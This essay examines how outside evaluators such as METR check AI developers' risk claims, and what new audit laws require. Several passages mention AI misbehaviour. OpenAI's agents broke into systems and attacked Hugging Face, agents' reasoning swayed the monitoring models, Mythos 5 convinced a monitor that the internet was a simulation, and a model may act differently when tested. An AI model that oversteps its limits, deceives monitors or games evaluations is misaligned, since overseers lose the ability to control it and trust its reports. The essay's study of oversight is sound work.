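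Soon after starting, METR received a draft review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. This probably saved time, but it also meant that METR knew two other conclusions before giving its own. METR still disagreed with parts of Anthropic's reasoning and evidence. For example, it thought that Opus 4 could have learned to behave differently in tests without ever reasoning about it in writing, so good behaviour in Anthropic's tests was weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed. METR still agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the model was not very capable.

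An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists 3 and 9. Anthropic fixed many of the problems between the two versions, and some issues in the final list were new. A reader who sees only the final list will therefore underestimate how much the review achieved.

### A survey of sixteen employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. The model was too capable for most of the tests Anthropic used to measure this, so the main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

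METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious problems with a survey of Anthropic employees. The lowest answer an employee could give was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people who each thought there was a 40% chance would have given the same answer as sixteen who thought it impossible. Anthropic also stated in the survey's title and introduction that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold.

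Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them to clarify what they meant, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Some of the five may well have misread the question, but some of the other eleven may have too, and nobody seems to have followed up with them. Rechecking only the alarming answers can only reduce their number. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it received only summaries of the conversations.

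One of the five never answered the question directly, but Anthropic had counted this person as a no. METR learned this from its correspondence with Anthropic and said the published claim was inaccurate. It then wrote two reviews, one of the report as it stood and one of the corrected version it expected. METR (2026) recommends reading the first, which is a sensible way to keep a corrected error on the record. METR (2026) had also reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on the same model in March.

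METR agreed that the risk was very low, but didn't think Anthropic's evidence was enough to show it. It relied instead on its own earlier tests of Opus 4.6, and on the absence of any credible report, after months of use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. This was the most independent part of the review, because an error in Anthropic's survey could not affect either source.

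However, months of public use can reassure people only about a model that has already been released. METR wrote that without outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information and might have raised critical objections. An evaluator reviewing an unreleased model lacks that evidence, and its decision matters more because the developer can still hold the model back.

### A review written from the report alone

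METR's review of 20 October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), used much less information. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced that it would give evaluators wider access.

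A review based only on the risk reports would have missed both of the errors just described, because the reports did not contain the training details or the missing survey answer. METR learned of these only by corresponding with Anthropic. A reviewer who has only the report has to take its facts as given, just as someone checking software against the wrong requirements takes those requirements as given.

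A careful outside reading of an argument is still useful. In the May review, METR pointed out that Anthropic had tried to rule out only the full automation of AI research, though progress could also accelerate dangerously if AI did all the experiments and people only chose the direction. Anyone reading Anthropic's report closely could have spotted that gap without access to confidential documents. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up METR's verdict as questioning the report's method but affirming that the risk is low.

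Greater access can reveal more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with extensive internal data, found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold. But the two reviews covered different sections of the August report, so they don't compare the same check with more and less information.

### Vetoes, redactions and silent exits

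Anthropic had the right to veto METR's reviews of May and October 2026 but did not use it, and redacted nothing from either. Jurkovic and colleagues changed some wording and improved a point of method after Anthropic commented, but kept all their conclusions.

This reflects well on Anthropic, but METR agreed each time that the risk was low. A developer has much less reason to suppress criticism of its evidence than a finding that its model is dangerous, and nobody yet knows what would happen to a review with such a finding.

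In the May case, Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way. This safeguard is easy to adopt and underrated. If METR had announced a review and then published nothing, people would have asked why, so a veto would have hurt Anthropic even if METR could not explain it.

METR made nearly the opposite arrangement for its study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies could not veto the public report, but each could withdraw at any point before approving the release of its confidential information. METR would not have disclosed that a company had withdrawn.

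A developer's unannounced withdrawal can distort the findings even if every published sentence is true. Suppose ten developers join a study and two have serious problems. If one of those two withdraws unannounced, the public sees problems at one developer in nine (11%) instead of two in ten (20%). METR does not report that any company left, but under these terms readers could not tell if one had.

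The companies could also redact or anonymise confidential information about themselves. METR mentioned these changes in the report only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits, but did not ask for their approval.

METR acknowledges that it depends on good working relationships with developers, and that in some cases it dropped an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. Dropping weak and marginal claims is ordinary editing, and METR stands by its conclusions. But a customer or regulator deciding which developer to trust would want those comparisons, and an evaluator that didn't need to be invited back would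 have had less reason to omit them.

METR deserves credit for publishing all this. In IEEE's terms, it is financially independent of developers but has much less managerial independence. METR says that the study was not designed to provide robust accountability and that future studies should have clearer disclosure rules.

### One week of a two-month incident

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate. Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had much more direct evidence than a reviewer of a risk report has, because they could study what the agents had done and written.

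The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the week of the attack on Hugging Face, although its agents had been breaking into systems for about two months. The researchers spent only a few days in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI's own 38-page report covers the whole two months, but in less depth than METR's 91-page report, and it is the only published account of most of the incident.

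OpenAI probably chose the most important week, and a narrow question can be a good use of a short visit. But reviewing one week is less suited to finding out why nobody at OpenAI noticed the agents earlier, which depends mostly on what happened in the weeks the investigators did not cover.

Even one week produced more material than three people could read. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some 700 joined the attack. At one minute per item, three people working 40 hours a week would need nearly ten weeks to read everything. The investigators therefore used AI models to help with the analysis, and those models were similar to the ones under investigation.

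Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the analysis "very credulous" and said the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. Anthropic's monitor had the same weakness when it accepted Mythos 5's claim that the internet was a simulation.

### Free access instead of fees

METR is funded by donations and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. Its donors include foundations, individuals and the UK government's AISI, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. Its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing any that remain in its assessments.

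METR accepts what it describes as significant free use of AI companies' models, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A developer could raise METR's costs by withdrawing this free use, or end some of its work by withdrawing access to unreleased models. The second threat seems more serious, because donors could cover the extra costs but could not supply a model that only the developer has.

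Refusing fees therefore removes one source of pressure but leaves another. The remaining pressure is probably weaker than that on a pollution auditor whose income depends on pleasing the plant. METR can survive losing a client, and its donors presumably want accurate findings. It also criticised the 16-person survey, which an organisation afraid of being dropped would be unlikely to do. But METR's account of the unflattering claims it left out shows that the pressure has some effect.

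People also move between these organisations. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and co-wrote the October 2026 review, previously worked at OpenAI. Ryan Greenblatt was not on METR's staff when he worked on the Hugging Face investigation, but METR now lists him as technical staff. Neither fact is evidence of bias, and somebody who has worked at a developer may know better what to ask. This movement also means that people at different evaluators may have similar training and assumptions, which makes a second opinion more likely to miss the same things as the first.

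### Tests by a competitor and by governments

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, without a separate evaluator, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, while o3 did well. OpenAI found that Claude models often refused to answer factual questions when they were unsure, up to 70% of the time in some tests.

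A competitor brings its own tests and expertise, and has no commercial reason to flatter the company it reviews. So the two companies were technically independent in a way that a reader of a risk report cannot be. But each knew the other was about to publish an assessment of its models, which gave both a reason to be polite. They also work on similar models with similar methods, so they may overlook the same dangers. And since the models were already on sale, neither company could have prevented a release.

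Governments have tested models before release, when the results can still affect what the developer does. In 2024, AISI and its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both agencies are publicly funded and can draw on government specialists in security and weapons, whom a small non-profit would struggle to hire.

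In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had discovered two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. CAISI found them by attacking the product itself, so the findings did not depend on whether OpenAI had described the product's security accurately.

Developers took part in this testing voluntarily, though, and still decided what to hand over and when. A government evaluator that can't demand access depends on developers much as METR does, even with a larger budget. AISI also helps to fund METR and works with it, so their findings are not quite independent of each other.

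In 2025, CAISI tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek without needing anyone's cooperation, because DeepSeek had released them for anyone to download. CAISI ran them on its own computers, chose its own questions and published criticism that DeepSeek could not edit. But it could not learn from the downloaded files how DeepSeek had trained the models or what the company's staff knew about them, and METR had managed to correct Anthropic's answers to questions of that kind.

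## Outside evaluators working inside an AI developer

An evaluator who works inside a developer can learn things they could not learn from downloaded files, but only for as long as the developer lets them stay. Anthropic announced such an arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026. Reuters reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

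Three weeks later METR published a long assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. That work began in August and is separate from the embedded programme, but it is a good test of the idea. It shows that outsiders can learn a lot inside a developer but may be able to pass on little of it.

### Three tiers of access

Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluator, and those who see more also get more freedom to publish.

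| Tier | What evaluators may see | What they may publish | Evaluator named so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | What they need for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Anything except what Anthropic redacts, and they can publicly challenge the redactions | None |
| Third | Roughly what an employee sees | Much the same as the second tier | METR |

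SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review.

Starting with limited access is sensible when the subject is biological weapons. But Anthropic will decide whether to expand SecureBio's access after reading what SecureBio wrote about Anthropic, which gives SecureBio a reason to go easy on the company. The researchers in Gujarat avoided this problem by tying auditors' bonuses to accuracy. Anthropic could do something similar by saying in advance what SecureBio must do to get more access, such as keeping confidential information safe.

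Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, is also joining as an evaluator. Its work would include testing models, attacking them to find weaknesses, and assessing whether they behave as intended. Anthropic says all its partnerships except the one with METR are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Anthropic is also talking to other organizations, including Hugging Face.

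Only METR currently seems able to publish a damaging finding that Anthropic would prefer to keep private, so there is less outside checking than the number of evaluators suggests.

### The dispute over who controls publication

Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they were worried about trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The announced terms are therefore probably better for METR than those Anthropic first wanted.

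METR set out its own terms on 14 October, the day before the announcement. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to let evaluators disclose redactions and limits on their access.

Anthropic's terms meet at least part of this. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, though it did have a veto over METR's May and October reviews. It can still require redactions, but only narrowly defined ones. METR can publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

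Timely publication may be the most important of METR's requests, because a company that has given up its veto can still argue about redactions for months. A finding about an unreleased model is much less useful once the model has been on sale for half a year. A deadline for proposing redactions would be a simple way to limit these delays.

The right to object in public is useful but limited. If METR says that a redaction hides something important and Anthropic says that it hides a trade secret, readers can't tell who is right, and both may be. Another person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. The November assessment contained a lot of this kind of information.

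### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

If AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, dangerous abilities could appear sooner than anyone has planned for. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI has sped up this research at the company. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic let METR use its models for free, and METR used them mostly to analyse data.

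METR got most of the data it asked for, including test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for training, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. Anthropic withheld a few relevant items that it considered too sensitive. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, includes a long extract ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors).

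METR also held about 15 interviews, compared with the single one behind its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report. If one in ten of the relevant employees knew about an error, 15 interviews would have included at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.79

or 79%, up from 10%. The person would also have had to mention it, and Anthropic and METR had agreed to keep particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews.

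METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers who it believes know more than anyone else at the company about measuring this acceleration. The two researchers collected data, ran analyses and gave feedback. Outsiders probably could not have understood so much material in eleven weeks without such help. But through this help, METR also learned how Anthropic interpreted the evidence while METR was still forming its own view, as in a primed check.

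METR does not seem to have simply adopted Anthropic's view or kept its own earlier one. It had previously thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to get harder and progress depends on computing power. Its team members also disagreed about the final estimate, which is healthier than quick agreement.

### Twice as fast, give or take a lot

METR's main conclusion is that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, where it is fairly clear what counts as success. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

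The main published evidence is an index that Anthropic calls AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. METR compared how fast the scores have grown since October 2025 with how fast they grew before:

acceleration = growth per year since October 2025 ÷ growth per year before it

The estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic has made about as much progress in the past year as in the previous two years.

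The confidence interval understates the uncertainty a little because it does not include doubts about how to do the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this number may be lower either because Anthropic's early scores were misleadingly low or because its models are less tuned to tests than other companies' models.

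The estimate of 1.9 is a ratio, so it depends heavily on growth in the starting period. If Anthropic's real growth before October 2025 was a third faster than the scores suggest, the estimate falls to about 1.4 (1.9 ÷ 1.33), even with the same figure for growth over the past year. METR lists an unusually slow early period among the reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration.

Anthropic supplied the scores, so a mistake in them could have affected METR's analysis. A constant error, such as five extra points on every score, would not change the growth rate. A change in how Anthropic ran the tests around October 2025 would be much worse, because it could look exactly like acceleration. METR saw sample tasks and how the models' answers were graded, so it had some chance of noticing a mistake.

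Access to unreleased models changed the estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three such models that finished training between July and October. According to thezvi, adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and someone looking only at public models could argue there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace. Even a skilled outsider could not have worked this out from public data.

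### How much of the speed comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, because Anthropic's training compute had not started growing faster. It also thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect. In informal polls and interviews, those using the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, users of Mythos 5 had reported being about six times as productive.

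A 12-fold gain for individuals can fit with a company that moves only twice as fast. Suppose that AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and does nothing for the rest, such as waiting for experiments to finish. The work then takes

0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.50

of the time it used to, so the whole is about twice as fast. But people are poor at judging how long a task would have taken them without help, and METR warns that these reports are hard to interpret. They are weak support for the estimate of two, and would be weak support for almost any other estimate as well.

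METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration within the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or computing power. It found no significant ones, but it is not confident in this conclusion because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as more detailed information arrived. This is a good argument for long visits, since an evaluator who left after three weeks would have relied on one of the earlier answers.

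### What the public risk report left out

Anthropic's August risk report has a public and a private version, and METR could read both. In public, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly be above two.

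METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it was not false, but it left out the doubt. That made the acceleration sound smaller and more certain than Anthropic believed it to be. The difference between 1.97 and 2, trivial in most contexts, matters here because doubling is a natural threshold for raising an alarm, and a company that reports being below that threshold sounds much safer than one that cannot tell whether it has crossed it.

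The omission affected how others described the report. In *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Benzinga told investors that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast, but did not mention that the company thought it might be. A reviewer with only the public version would have made the same mistake.

METR agreed in its separate review that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, so the wording did not hide a serious danger. But METR thought the models might have crossed the early warning threshold, and an early warning is not much use if the public version leaves it out.

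### The redacted evidence

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information in it, a much broader right than it kept in the embedded programme. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what was left out, unlike readers of METR's study of four companies, who could not tell whether any company had withdrawn. The omitted material includes a detailed description of the data and, according to thezvi, the analysis of bottlenecks.

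METR writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to put it together. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement, as well as its honesty, more than METR thinks is ideal. Someone who relies only on the published analysis could reasonably think the acceleration is anywhere from slight to threefold.

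Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions on the day METR published, in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing exactly what is driving the speedup would show other developers how to go faster, and so would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He also says the information is commercially sensitive, that METR had complete independence to form its conclusions, and that many of them match his own.

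The roadmap argument is a good one, because a report about the dangers of fast progress shouldn't teach everybody how to speed up. But Anthropic's commercial interests lead to the same redactions, so nobody outside can tell which reason decided a particular case. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the company was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, in what could be the largest such sale ever. Investors may find a doubling in speed attractive, so the headline was probably less unwelcome to Anthropic than it would have been to a company that wasn't about to sell shares.

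A few weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, had made the case for openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argues that AI companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify properly. She thinks outside investigators should mainly produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists will have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they shouldn't have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

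She expects three benefits. Companies would learn about each other's safety work in enough detail to copy it, which is awkward for competitors to arrange privately. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from moving fast, could join the debate about standards. And people could judge the evaluators' work. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers can't tell a careful investigation from a lazy one, and a company can hire a friendly evaluator without anyone noticing.

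Cotra and McCandlish disagree less than it may appear. Cotra accepts that some redactions are necessary, and she most wants companies to share details about keeping AI under control, while McCandlish worries about sharing details of how to make AI more capable. An editor could often separate the two kinds of detail in a report on monitoring, but in a report on how fast research is moving, most of the evidence about risk also shows how to speed research up.

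Her point about evaluating the evaluators still applies. Cotra has said that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the company seems to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Someone who doubts this cannot look up the evidence to dispute it.

A second person can check evidence that is not public. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report, and Anthropic declined. He then asked on 4 December for a copy in confidence by the 11th (Byrne 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). He accepts that there may be reasons not to publish the material, but does not think they justify keeping it from a committee whose job is to scrutinise AI. thezvi wants the US Congress to go further and use a subpoena.

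Byrne's argument is stronger, because the roadmap argument is about competitors and a committee of MPs does not train models. More readers would still mean more chances of a leak, but having a few specialists read the report on Anthropic's premises could reduce that risk. Ideally, they would write down their own estimate from the evidence before seeing METR's. AISI has the expertise to do this, but it helps to fund METR, so a reader without that connection would be even better.

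### What happened with resident bank examiners

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, who are employed by a regulator but work for long periods inside a large bank. The comparison is apt, but it is not entirely reassuring about the evaluators' independence.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine what had gone wrong with its supervision of banks. His 2009 report described the supervisors as too deferential to the banks. One person he interviewed said that capture, in which a regulator comes to see things the way the bank does, had set in within three weeks.

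Examiners can also miss things without being captured. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades made in London. The following year, a US Senate subcommittee found that the bank had left the trading unit's results out of some of its regular reports to its main regulator, which had examiners working at the bank. The examiners were slow to ask for the missing results. Working on site is of limited use if examiners still wait for the company to send them information. METR's access to internal systems should help, provided its staff look for information themselves.

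The usual remedy for capture is rotation, and American regulators generally move a bank's lead examiner after about five years. Rotation on that schedule should prevent the closest friendships, but it does little if examiners can start to identify with a bank within weeks. Another drawback is that each new examiner needs time to understand an enormous bank, just as METR needed weeks to understand Anthropic's bottlenecks.

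Rotating between organisations may work better than rotating staff within one. Many American banks with state charters are examined by state and federal supervisors in turn, on a schedule the bank does not choose. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) to compare how the two treated the same banks. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating nearly twice as often as state supervisors did. The researchers found no sign that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks, so this simple form of regulatory capture was probably not the reason.

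The alternation showed that the two supervisors were applying different standards, which nobody could have learned by watching only one of them, though it did not make either supervisor right. People could make the same comparison if METR and another evaluator took turns inside Anthropic, but the other evaluator would need METR's level of access, which none of the others has yet.

### OpenAI's pledge to match

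OpenAI promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, but its most substantial known step since then is smaller than that. METR reports, in an entry dated 22 October, that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misalignment. They found several new vulnerabilities.

This was a good check of its kind, because the two examined the system itself and found faults in it. But a METR employee had done much the same at Anthropic in March, months before either company promised to embed evaluators. A three-week project also ends when the developer expects it to. To match what Anthropic announced, OpenAI would have to let evaluators stay, give up any veto over their findings, and allow them to complain publicly about redactions.

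Other companies have been less specific. The Indian Express reports that Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call by Anthropic's chief executive for a slowdown, but that support does not commit them to letting outside evaluators work inside their companies.

Access to a second developer would also help settle what METR found at Anthropic. METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included other companies' models, but it had internal scores only for Anthropic's. If OpenAI's unreleased models have also improved unusually fast in the past year, the gap between the two estimates would be smaller.

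## What laws and the 2026 White House accord ask of AI auditors

METR could study Anthropic from the inside only because Anthropic agreed to it, and nobody can make OpenAI keep its promise to allow the same. A law can make outside checks compulsory. In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require one for large AI developers, and California passed two laws about the people who do these checks. The European Union has a code of practice on outside checks, and six technology companies signed an accord at the White House.

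| | Illinois (SB 315) | California (SB 813 and AB 1405) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be checked | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | Nobody | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, with exceptions |
| Who picks and pays | The developer, but pay can't depend on the result | The client; for designated organisations, pay can't depend on the result | The developer picks |
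| Barred ties | A financial interest in either direction | Interests that would impair independence, auditing one's own work, job talks during the audit | Financial, operational or management dependence |
| Access owed | Everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents | None, but the auditor must report gaps | Adequate access, information and time |
| Who sees the result | The public and state officials, with redactions | The client | The EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary |
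| After a bad finding | A fine, if the state sues and wins | No set consequence | Possible fines or withdrawal of the model under the AI Act |
| Who checks the auditor | Nobody named | The state, mostly after complaints | The developer, which must justify its choice to the AI Office |

Illinois audits begin in 2028, so in December 2026 no developer yet has to hire an auditor under either state's laws.

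### Illinois and the developer's own rules

The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. California and New York already had laws on frontier AI, but neither law requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

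Each large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. Once a year, an auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with this part of the law, which includes following its own framework. Engineers would call this verification, not validation. The developer's framework defines which abilities count as dangerous, so an auditor could truthfully report full compliance even if the framework set that threshold far too high.

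The audit could still catch a lot. The same part of the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the auditor is entitled to unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. Every Illinois auditor will therefore be able to compare the public and private versions of a risk report, as METR did at Anthropic. But the auditor may not be able to do much about a misleading sentence, because the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

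The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including which employees and contractors are responsible for carrying them out. An auditor could use this requirement to ask who confirms that a contractor's test environment has no internet access. But the law does not require the auditor to test the connection, and a less thorough auditor might accept a signed statement from the contractor.

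Developers may protect their secrets by making auditors work on the premises and forbidding them to take notes, copy documents or keep anything. These restrictions make leaks less likely, but they also make the audit harder to retrace later. The US Navy keeps the evidence behind a submarine's certification for the life of the vessel. Illinois requires the developer to keep the auditor's report, but does not require anyone to keep the auditor's working papers.

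The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and must explain the redactions as far as it can without revealing the secret. It is less clear what state officials may see. One clause gives them access to the report "with redactions, upon request". Another exempts unredacted copies they hold from freedom of information requests, which suggests they will sometimes have them. If officials can see only what the public sees, they will struggle to judge whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing finding.

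A bad report does not stop a developer from releasing a model. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Publicity will probably matter more than the penalty, because the auditor must describe any material deviations and the developer cannot withhold the whole report, as Anthropic could have done with METR's reviews in May and October.

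The Illinois law requires the auditor to be competent and follow generally accepted auditing standards, and it bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. It does not define a financial interest. Owning the developer's shares surely counts, but it is much less obvious whether a large consulting contract does, or METR's free use of developers' models. The law does not limit how many years an auditor can stay with one client, and it does not name anyone to review the auditor's work.

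### California's rules for auditors

California, by contrast, wrote rules for auditors but did not require any developer to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws on 9 September 2026.

The first, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a class of "independent verification organizations". A state agency has until the start of 2028 to decide how an organisation qualifies and what would make it lose that status. The agency must consider whether applicants are free from control by the companies they assess. It must also consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. Consulting these engineers is sensible because they know the technology, but it gives the companies a say in how strict their auditors will be.

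The second, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets up a public registry. From 2029, auditors must register before selling an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. They may not evaluate systems they helped build. A firm also may not assign an audit to anyone who, as an employee of the client, had a material role in the subject of the audit during the previous 12 months.

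An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor could start work for the client within days of signing the report. An auditor who hopes to do that has a reason to be lenient during the audit.

The auditor must list what it did not assess and any material gaps in its evidence or access, which is better than anything the Illinois law requires. METR has usually volunteered this information, but an evaluator less willing to annoy its client might not. Unfortunately, the report goes to the client, and the law does not require the client to publish it.

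The state can investigate a registered auditor after a complaint, and can remove it from the registry. No one is required to repeat a sample of the auditor's work, which engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Complaints will tend to come from people who know something went wrong, so they are a poor way to find audits in which the auditor and the client both missed a problem. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead of the registry's, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

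Registration may also be expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) estimated that carrying out an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, and the state may set fees high enough to cover its reasonable costs. If 50 auditors split the lower figure equally, each would pay $100,000 a year. That would burden a small non-profit evaluator far more than a large accounting firm.

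The two states' laws would fill some of each other's gaps if used together. A developer could hire a California-designated organisation for its Illinois audit, though neither state requires this. The record-keeping rules could conflict, because California requires registered auditors to keep the documentation behind their results for at least 10 years, and Illinois lets developers forbid auditors to keep documents.

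Congress may eventually replace this patchwork. According to DLA Piper (2026), two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a discussion draft that would have the federal government license and oversee verification organisations. Large developers would still choose which organisation to hire. Virginia has ordered a study of the idea. Illinois will let developers comply with a federal law instead of its own, provided that the federal law requires audits at least as demanding as the state's.

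### The European code and the White House accord

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but signing it is a convenient way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test models that pose systemic risk. This is a more direct examination than the Illinois audit because the evaluators test the model itself.

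A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer looks for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The first exception depends heavily on the developer's own judgement of similarity. Boeing, for example, thought the low-speed version of MCAS was similar enough to the high-speed version not to need a new assessment.

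The code's definition of independence rules out financial, operational and management dependence on the developer. California's SB 813 uses much the same wording but leaves out financial dependence, and separately allows payment at market rates. This is probably more realistic, but it means a Californian verification organisation could earn most of its income from a single developer if the agency doesn't object.

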